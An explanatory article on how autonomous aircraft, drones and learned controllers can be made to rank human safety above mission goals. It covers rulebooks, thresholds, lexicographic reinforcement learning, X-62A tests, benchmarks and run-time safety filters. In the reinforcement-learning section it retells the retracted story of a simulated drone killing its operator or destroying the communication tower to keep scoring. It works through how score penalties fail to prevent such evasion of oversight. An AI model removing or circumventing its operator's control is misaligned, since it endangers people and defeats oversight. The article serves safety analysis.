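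| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 400 | Marsh |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 350 | Marsh |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 | Airstrip |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Destination |

With a threshold of 200, the marsh and the airstrip tie on deaths. The marsh exceeds the damage threshold by $190,000 and the airstrip doesn't, so the aircraft lands at the airstrip. With a threshold of 500, all three options tie on deaths. The damage rule eliminates the marsh, the other two options tie on damage, and the aircraft continues to its destination because it would arrive on time.

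The damage threshold matters too. Without it, the $3,000 difference in damage would send the aircraft to the airstrip, and lateness would not count.

### Searching for a manoeuvre in time

A real aircraft or car can follow countless paths, so the software needs a fast way to search them. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, published an algorithm for this in September. The algorithm describes each path by a few numbers and divides the range of possible paths into boxes. It then works through the rules from the top:

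1. It estimates the risk of the path at the centre of each box.
2. It uses a limit on how quickly risk can change between similar paths to calculate the lowest and highest risk possible anywhere in the box.
3. It discards any box that can't contain a path as good as the best one found so far, splits the widest remaining box in two and repeats.
4. When the time for that rule runs out, or every remaining path meets the threshold, it passes the surviving paths to the next rule.

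For example, if the risk at the centre is 5 and can't change by more than 2 within the box, every path in the box has a risk of at least 3. If the threshold is 1 and the algorithm has already found a path with a risk of 2, it can discard the whole box. The algorithm can stop at any time and return a path and a limit on how much better another path could have been at each level.

Wongpiromsarn first tested the algorithm on an artificial problem with one rule and a known answer. After 900 steps, it gave as tight a guarantee as the best competing method and had ruled out poor candidates faster. A simple grid search found answers of similar quality but gave no guarantee.

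The more realistic test simulated a car merging between two others on a highway. The computer tested each path in the same 200 scenarios, in which other drivers might react promptly, late, weakly or not at all. The collision rule used the average of the worst 5% of scenarios, and the rules on braking and following distance used the worst 10%. Comfort depended only on the car's own path.

| Rule, from the top | Threshold | Excess at the start | Excess at the end |
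| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap with another car | 1.5 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Braking forced on the car behind | 2.75 m/s² | 0.28 | 0 |
| Shortfall from a three-second gap | 2 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| Discomfort score | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The algorithm took an average of 50.3 milliseconds and used about 370 risk evaluations. It found its final path within the first 22 milliseconds. These times exclude the risk evaluations, which could take much longer than the search because each might involve 200 simulated merges. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces the simulation in practice. That would be faster, but the guarantee does not yet cover the network's errors. The guarantee also depends on a limit on how quickly risk can change, which Wongpiromsarn estimated from samples and then increased as a precaution.

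The result is promising for driving but provides little evidence about safety in the air. The car's starting path already met the collision threshold, so the algorithm never had to reduce the risk of a crash. The threshold was also loose, because an average overlap of 1.5 centimetres over the worst 10 scenarios would allow one crash in 200 merges if the cars overlapped by no more than 15 centimetres.

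Aircraft also need much lower thresholds than 200 scenarios can test. If a manoeuvre had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, 200 scenarios would have only about a 2% chance of including a death. A planner could instead use the formula for expected casualties, or concentrate its simulations on rare failures.

### Slack, an earlier remedy

Researchers had addressed the rigidity of strict priority before rulebooks. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) model a machine that makes a series of decisions with uncertain results. They object that a strict order would rule out taking a minimal risk even for a large cut in costs. They therefore allow slack, an amount by which the machine may fall short of the best possible result on one objective to improve a lower-ranked one.

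In *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray and Zilberstein consider a semi-autonomous driving problem in which they seek to keep trips short and let the car do as much of the driving as possible. Allowing some slack on trip length lets the car take a slightly longer route if it can drive more of that route itself.

Slack is measured from the best available option, whereas Wongpiromsarn's threshold is a fixed level. The difference matters when every option is dangerous. Suppose a storm adds 1,000 expected deaths per million to each landing place in the earlier example. With a threshold of 200, all three places exceed it, so strict priority applies again and the aircraft ditches in the marsh. With slack of 300, the aircraft can still land at the airstrip, because its risk is 90 per million above the marsh's.

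But slack can make choices inconsistent, because losing an option the aircraft would not have used can change what it chooses. Without the storm, suppose the aircraft has slack of 300 deaths per million and $5,000 of damage. The marsh has the lowest risk, at 10, so the aircraft may accept up to 310. That excludes the destination, and the aircraft chooses the airstrip because landing there does less damage than landing in the marsh. Now suppose the marsh has frozen over and is no longer an option. The lowest risk is now the airstrip's 100, so the aircraft may accept up to 400, which allows the destination. The destination's damage is also within the slack, so the aircraft flies on to arrive on time, at four times the airstrip's risk to people.

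With a fixed threshold of 200, the aircraft would choose the airstrip in both cases. Wongpiromsarn proves that comparisons in a risk-aware rulebook are consistent, so an aircraft that prefers the marsh to the airstrip and the airstrip to the destination can't also prefer the destination to the marsh.

Slack doesn't determine which objective should come first. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use it to limit the harmful side effects of a machine's work, but they make the assigned task the primary objective. On an aircraft, that order would put the mission above safety and protect people only as far as the slack on the mission allowed.

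### Choices that flip at the threshold

With a threshold of 100 deaths per million, the airstrip just passes. If a new population estimate raises its risk to 101, the aircraft ditches in the marsh instead and does $195,000 more damage. Estimates of ground risk can easily be wrong by far more than 1%, so the choice between two very different results would depend on luck. The choice could even switch back and forth during the approach as new data arrived.

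A weighted sum also switches between options at some point, but the two options have equal totals there, so a small error leads to a choice that is only slightly worse as measured by the sum. At a risk threshold, one option can be much worse than the other. A designer can keep the aircraft from switching repeatedly between landing sites by requiring a clear improvement before it abandons one, but the initial choice remains sensitive to small errors.

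One defence of a fixed limit is that it is predictable. Drivers accept that 101 km/h is illegal where the limit is 100, even though the extra danger is tiny, because everyone can know the limit and check whether a car obeyed it. This defence is weaker for a limit on an aircraft's risk, because no instrument shows that risk.

Thresholds also treat risks just below them as zero. The designer can reduce this problem by adding another rule for the remaining risk. Suppose the rules, in order, cover deaths above 500 per million, damage above $10,000, any remaining risk to people, and lateness. All three landing places pass the first rule, the marsh fails on damage, and the airstrip beats the destination because its remaining risk is 100 per million instead of 400. The aircraft no longer quadruples the risk to people just to arrive on time. But the tiny-risk problem returns between the last two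 rules, where even a one-in-a-billion difference in risk would outweigh a day's delay.

### Small risks across a large fleet

A risk threshold that looks strict for one decision can allow deaths to add up over many decisions. If a delivery fleet makes 2 million route choices a year, each with an expected death toll just under a threshold of one in a million, it would kill nearly two people a year on average while recording no excess risk.

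This problem is smaller in emergencies because they are much rarer. If a fleet had 100 emergencies a year and a threshold of 200 deaths per million emergencies, options that met the threshold would cause at most 0.02 expected deaths a year, or an average of one every 50 years.

The operator can derive the threshold from a safety target for the whole fleet, as regulators do when they turn a safety target into an allowed failure rate. If the target is one death in ten years, or 0.1 deaths a year, and the fleet makes 2 million choices a year, the threshold for each choice is 1 in 20 million. The operator would have to lower the threshold as the fleet grew.

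Applying the threshold to the whole flight also limits the total risk. If a drone makes 20 route choices per flight and checks each one separately, it can take nearly 20 times the permitted risk without exceeding the threshold on any one choice. Wongpiromsarn's rules apply to a trajectory, which can cover the entire flight, so the designer can prevent this.

### Who sets the number, and whether to price it openly

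Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the important rules on safety and liability after public debate. This could require many decisions. The rulebooks in nuTonomy's cars had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. With Wongpiromsarn's extension, each rule would also need a risk measure and a threshold.

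Software might learn some of these thresholds from experts or accident records, as Wongpiromsarn suggests for future research. Learning is safer for minor rules, such as how much clearance to leave around a parked vehicle, than for rules about risk to life. Thresholds learned from the officers in the San Diego crash would have reproduced their overconfidence.

A threshold also implies a price on life, which varies from case to case. With a threshold of 200, the cargo aircraft chooses the airstrip over the marsh. This avoids $195,000 of damage per emergency but adds 90 deaths per million emergencies, so preventing each death would cost about $2.2 billion. Few people would object to not spending that much. With a threshold of 500, the aircraft chooses the destination over the airstrip, which avoids a day's delay but adds 300 deaths per million emergencies. It would make the same choice even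 if the delay cost the operator nothing.

This inconsistency is a good argument for a weighted sum with a publicly stated price on a life. At $10 million a life, the destination's extra risk costs $3,000 and its extra damage another $3,000, so the aircraft should fly on only if the delay would cost more than $6,000. The public can dispute the $10 million, and the software values a life the same in every decision. A weighted sum also credits every reduction in risk, which discourages the fleet from using up all the risk that a threshold permits.

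The drawback is that a valuable enough mission can justify almost any danger. At the same price per life, avoiding a delay that costs $1 million would be worth a 1 in 10 chance of killing a bystander. According to Oxford, Wongpiromsarn objects that adjusting the weights doesn't solve this, because other benefits can still offset safety.

A rulebook can combine the two approaches. Its top rule could count only risk above 200 deaths per million, and the rule below could add the remaining risk, priced at $10 million a life, to the costs of damage and delay. The aircraft would reject a destination that exceeded the limit whenever a safer option met it, however valuable the cargo, but would still accept reasonable costs to reduce smaller risks. A small change in risk near the limit could still change the choice, and regulators would have to defend both the limit and the price instead of a single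 number.

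## Aircraft controllers trained on a mission score

Unlike rule-based software, a controller trained by reinforcement learning has no written ranking to check before each choice. It tries actions in a simulator, receives points for the results and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. Designers who want it to put people above the mission have to build that ranking into the points, change how the training works, or add separate software that can overrule the controller in flight.

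### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that had turned on its operator. In his account, quoted in Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator*, the drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator had the final decision on each attack and sometimes refused. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* recounts the second half of the story, in which the Air Force trained the drone not to kill the operator and it instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

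No such simulation took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, added a correction to its website on 2 June, saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run one. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible and said the Air Force didn't need to run the experiment to know that (Vice's *AI-controlled drone goes rogue, kills human operator in USAF simulated test*).

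The story is therefore not evidence of how a real drone behaves, and its plausibility depends on details it leaves out. The drone would have to be able to fire without permission, since no operator would approve an attack on themselves. If the software locked the weapon until the operator approved, killing the operator would leave the drone unable to earn points. The simulation would also have to let the drone hit the operator, and the drone would have to do so by chance before it could learn that this raised its score.

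### Why a penalty only sets a price

The scoring problem in the story is real, and arithmetic is enough to show it. Suppose that the drone earns 10 points for each missile site, that there are ten sites, and that the operator refuses permission for five. The last three columns give the drone's total score when killing the operator costs it nothing, 40 points or 1,000 points:

| Behaviour | Sites destroyed | No penalty | 40 points | 1,000 points |
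| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obey the operator | 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Kill the operator | 10 | 100 | 60 | −900 |
| Destroy the tower | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With a penalty of 40 points, killing the operator still scores higher than obeying. With a penalty of 1,000 points it scores lower, but destroying the tower has no penalty and scores highest. The designers could penalise that too, and then obeying would score highest of the three.

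That order holds only when the harm is certain and the mission is small. Suppose the drone can cut the operator's radio link by flying low over the control van, with a 4% chance of hitting the van and killing the operator. The average penalty is 40 points, which leaves an average total of 60. The drone would score 50 without cutting the link, so it takes the risk, as it would for any chance of death below 5%. In a larger campaign with 300 sites, half of them refused, the drone would gain 1,500 points and lose 1,000 even if it were certain to kill the operator.

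The penalty is a weight in a weighted sum, so it has the same weakness as placing a very high value on life. An infinite penalty would not help. Every flight carries some risk of a death, so all behaviours would score minus infinity.

Unlike a planner with a written formula, a reinforcement learner discovers a danger by encountering it. If a delivery drone's behaviour would kill someone once in 100,000 flights, and it trains on 10,000 simulated flights, the chance that no death occurs in training is about 90%. The size of the penalty for a death then makes no difference, because the drone never receives it. Designers can reduce this problem by simulating dangerous situations far more often than they occur, if they know which situations are dangerous.

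### Training on one objective at a time

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed training methods that give each objective its own reward. The controller learns to do as well as possible on the first objective, then as well as possible on the second without doing worse on the first. The researchers give Asimov's laws as an example of a task that a single score generally can't capture.

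One family of their algorithms learns a separate estimate for each objective of how well each action will turn out. The controller chooses an action by working through the objectives in order, allowing a small tolerance on each, much like the slack in earlier work by Wray and colleagues. Suppose the cargo aircraft estimates 10 expected deaths per million flights if it turns back, 12 if it flies around the town and 400 if it flies straight across. With a tolerance of 5, turning back and flying around both remain options after the first step. The aircraft then flies around the town because that gives it a better chance of completing the delivery.

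The other family adjusts the controller's behaviour directly. The algorithm first trains on safety until the safety score stops improving, and records that level. It then maximises:

mission score + λ × (safety score − recorded level + tolerance)

Here λ is a weight that rises whenever safety falls more than the tolerance below the recorded level. (In practice, the algorithm trains on both objectives at once and adjusts more slowly for the mission.) At any moment the combined objective is a weighted sum, but the designer doesn't have to guess the weight. If the controller starts giving up safety for the mission, λ grows until doing so no longer improves the sum.

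Skalse and colleagues prove that their algorithms reach the strict-priority answer under certain conditions. Two of the conditions for the first family are that the controller tries every action in every situation infinitely often, and that the tolerance is smaller than the smallest real difference between two actions, which designers generally can't know in advance. Without the second condition, the loss on the first objective is still at most the tolerance divided by (1 − γ), where γ is how much the next step counts relative to the present one. With γ at 0.99, a tolerance of 5 deaths per million could allow up to 500 extra deaths per million over a long series of decisions, which is more than the risk of flying straight across the town once.

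They also compared their algorithms with other methods for safe learning in three simulated tasks, running each algorithm ten times per task. In the first task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, their controllers learned to stay mostly inside a safe region. In the second task, the controller had to cross a grid that contained unsafe squares, and one step in ten went in a random direction. The controller from the first family was the safest, but it earned no reward. Two controllers from the second family were about as safe as the best competing methods and earned more reward.

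In the third task, a car had to cross an intersection in dense traffic. Every method crashed about as often as a car that chose its actions at random, but the cars learned to reach their destinations more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the algorithm moves on to the second objective when the first is too hard. This would be a bad way for an aircraft to fail, because a controller that can't learn to avoid people should not fly. Strict priority doesn't keep it on the ground, because it only requires the safest behaviour the controller has found.

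The algorithms also do not guarantee safety during training, so an aircraft would have to learn in a simulator. All three tasks had only two objectives, although in a separate test, training time grew less than proportionally with the number of objectives. Later research includes *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which combines the ordering with thresholds.

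### AI pilots on the X-62A

The best-known flights by learned controllers took place on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that software can fly. They were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA. ACE began with simulated dogfights, in which AI pilots beat human pilots five times out of five. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), those AI pilots had not yet learned the combat training rules or the limits that keep a pilot from damaging the jet. They had been trained on a score for winning, so the safety rules had to come from another source.

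Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that the team worked to "encode safety algorithms" for the AI pilot, sometimes revising flight control software within a day. The public accounts don't specify whether the rules were penalties in the score, constraints during training or separate code that checked the AI's commands. A penalty would only have lowered the AI's score for breaking a rule, so the AI could still have broken one if doing so gained enough points elsewhere. Teams probably had little chance to compare these methods. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that ACE training could take years and that teams had to work with a fixed task and training method.

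In the first flights, in December 2022, the AI flew against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The team found no major problems, but some results differed from those in the simulator (DARPA, 2023). In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The AI began with defensive manoeuvres, and the team moved on to nose-to-nose passes only after these had gone safely.

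Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between AI pilots. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that they could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, so a safety pilot would have had little time to correct a late mistake.

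DARPA says the AI that flew the X-62A never broke the training rules that protect pilots (FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*). This is fairly good evidence that safety can outrank the mission in a learned controller, because in a dogfight a pilot can often gain an advantage by flying closer or pulling harder than the rules allow. But the X-62A made only 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Even if the safety pilots never needed to step in, the true rate at which they would need to could still be as high as 13% of flights, at 95% confidence.

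The Air Force and DARPA also withheld the number of dogfights the AI won. Comparing that number with the five simulated wins would have shown roughly how much the safety rules reduced mission performance. The tests also could not show whether the AI would protect people before property, because a collision would have both endangered the pilots and destroyed the jets.

In July 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory flew an uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie for three hours under machine-learned control, with no safety pilot aboard. The aircraft flew within a "multi-layer safety framework", according to the US Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*.

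### Scoring a drone on ethics as well as success

A controller can get a high mission score while harming people if the score doesn't count that harm. To detect this, testers need to measure mission performance and harm separately. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that does so. It breaks five broad principles, including reliability, into 135 things a simulator can record, such as whether the drone correctly identified a vehicle. Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on conditions like rain and altitude. The drone's score is based on the difficulty of the tests it passes, and a separate confidence figure is based on the share it passes.

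Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated quadrotor that searches for military targets, such as a mobile radar, and marks them. They ran it in 215 configurations, varying the number and distance of civilians. The drone was good at telling civilians from military personnel and usually completed its mission. But its confidence was low on the test of whether it refrained from marking targets near bystanders, even in easy conditions. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

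The quadrotor failed as one would expect of a controller trained only on mission success, although its designers had programmed it to search rather than training it on a score. It could recognise bystanders, but its instructions did not make enough use of this ability.

They also present two runs that differ only in the priority order given to the drone, which took a different route in each. This shows that the drone follows an explicit order, but the order appears to have ranked search targets. To test EVAA's ranking, the runs would have to swap the priority of people and mission instead.

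REBAR's way of combining results could hide the fact that a drone is dangerous. When a drone fails a test, the benchmark drops that test from the score and lowers only the confidence. In a worked example, failing a test of difficulty 30 raises one score from 30 to 80, while the confidence falls from 100% to 50%. The confidence also counts every test equally, so a drone that passed nine of ten tests but failed the other by always marking targets near bystanders would get 90%. Anyone who ranks people above the mission should read the bystander result separately, as Diller and colleagues did.

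### Drones directed by language models

In some recent drones, a large language model turns plain requests into flight commands. Such a model learns mostly from text, so any ranking it follows comes from its general training and its instructions. *UAVBench* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions to test a model's perception, planning and decision-making on drone flights, but a model that answers correctly may still send the wrong command in flight.

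Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, connected 11 model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to simulated drones through a server that checks every command before passing it on. In one mission, the operator asked for a flight to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the permitted zone. Each configuration received the request five times on each of two autopilots, for 110 trials, and no drone left the zone. Across the whole study, which also tested some other models, the model declined this request in words in 49 trials. When a model sent the command instead, the server's geofence blocked it.

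Fewer than half of the 110 trials can therefore have ended in a refusal, so without the geofence, more than half could have sent a drone out of bounds. The request mentioned neither a boundary nor any people, so a model that sent the command may have had no reason to treat it as dangerous. Ramos Silva and Burke also tested whether the models would refuse a forged order to override the safety rules.

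*Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) brings people into the test. A simulated drone had to land within half a metre of a target without coming within a metre of a person. The study compared an ordinary planner, the same planner advised by a small language model, and a version that gave the model relevant reference information and forced its answers into a fixed format. Each figure is the share of 50 trials that succeeded:

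| Method | Open field | City | Forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner alone | 34% | 28% | 32% |
| With unaided language model | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| With constrained language model | 96% | 74% | 80% |

The unaided model made things worse because its invented or badly formed answers destabilised the planner. The constrained version used the same model, so most of the improvement came from controlling what the model received and could output. However, a drone that landed a metre off target counts as the same failure as one that flew at somebody, so the success rate doesn't show how often each method endangered a person.

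None of these tests gave a model an urgent mission that it could complete only by endangering someone, and then counted how often it went ahead. That would directly test whether it ranks people above the mission. Testers could repeat it with different odds of harm and more valuable cargo, to find out whether the model will endanger someone when the risk is low enough or the cargo is valuable enough.

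### Training the ranking in or enforcing it from outside

Ramos Silva and Burke treat the language model as an untrusted commander and rely on the server to stop it. Engineers can use run-time assurance to do the same for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) placed a run-time safety filter around a neural network in a simulation of the X-62A. The filter did not depend on how the network had learned to fly or what score it was trained to maximize.

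In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues flew a related system, Guardrails, on the real X-62A. Instead of switching abruptly to a backup manoeuvre, it blends the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The software predicts how much room the aircraft would have left if it immediately began the backup manoeuvre, a level U-turn. With plenty of room, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. As the aircraft nears a limit and the room shrinks to nothing, λ rises gradually to 1, at which point the backup has full control.

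A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force in 14 tests over five flights. Singletary and colleagues report that the safety filter succeeded in all 14, although the jet exceeded its g-limits by fractions of a g. Their simplified model of the aircraft had predicted no overshoot, so even a proven filter needs a margin for the difference between the model and the aircraft. The tests are still encouraging for learned controllers, because a pilot trying to break the limits is a harsher test than an AI that merely ignores them.

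Outside enforcement has a clear advantage when the danger is easy to measure. The filter can be small enough to prove correct, it works on the first flight, and it blocks unsafe actions no matter how many mission points they would earn. Machine-learned controllers don't yet have these advantages. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, told Breaking Defense in 2024 that there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. AIAA's *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research and Development Priorities* (2025) still listed safety assurance as one of the field's two most critical gaps.

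But a filter enforces only the limits it is given. Guardrails combines several limits by acting on whichever is closest to being violated, and treats them all as equally important. If the aircraft could avoid either a crowd or a no-fly zone but not both, nothing in the filter would put the crowd's safety first. EVAA's Moral Compass makes that choice, so a filter needs something similar before it can apply the full ranking.

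The fallback can also be wrong for the emergency. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) describes a supervisor that rejects unsafe human requests, and a monitor that stops a manoeuvre and puts the drone into an emergency hold. Holding position makes sense when the drone is about to hit a hill, but not when its battery is nearly empty above a street. In that case, the drone needs a planner, or a controller that has learned which bad options are worse, to choose the least harmful landing.

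REBAR's quadrotor is a good candidate for an external rule. It usually recognised bystanders, so a simple check could block it from marking any target within a set distance of a bystander. The check would fail when the camera missed somebody, but it would use information the drone already has and does not act on.

A designer who uses both methods has to decide whether to include the filter in training. If the controller trains without it, the filter's interventions in flight will be unfamiliar and the controller may respond badly. If it trains with the filter, it may learn to fly right at the limit, because the filter always prevents the crash that would incur a penalty. If a sensor fault then disabled the filter, the controller would never have learned to keep a safe distance. Deducting points each time the filter intervenes would discourage flying at the limit, and designers could also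 switch the filter off in some simulated flights to test the controller without it.
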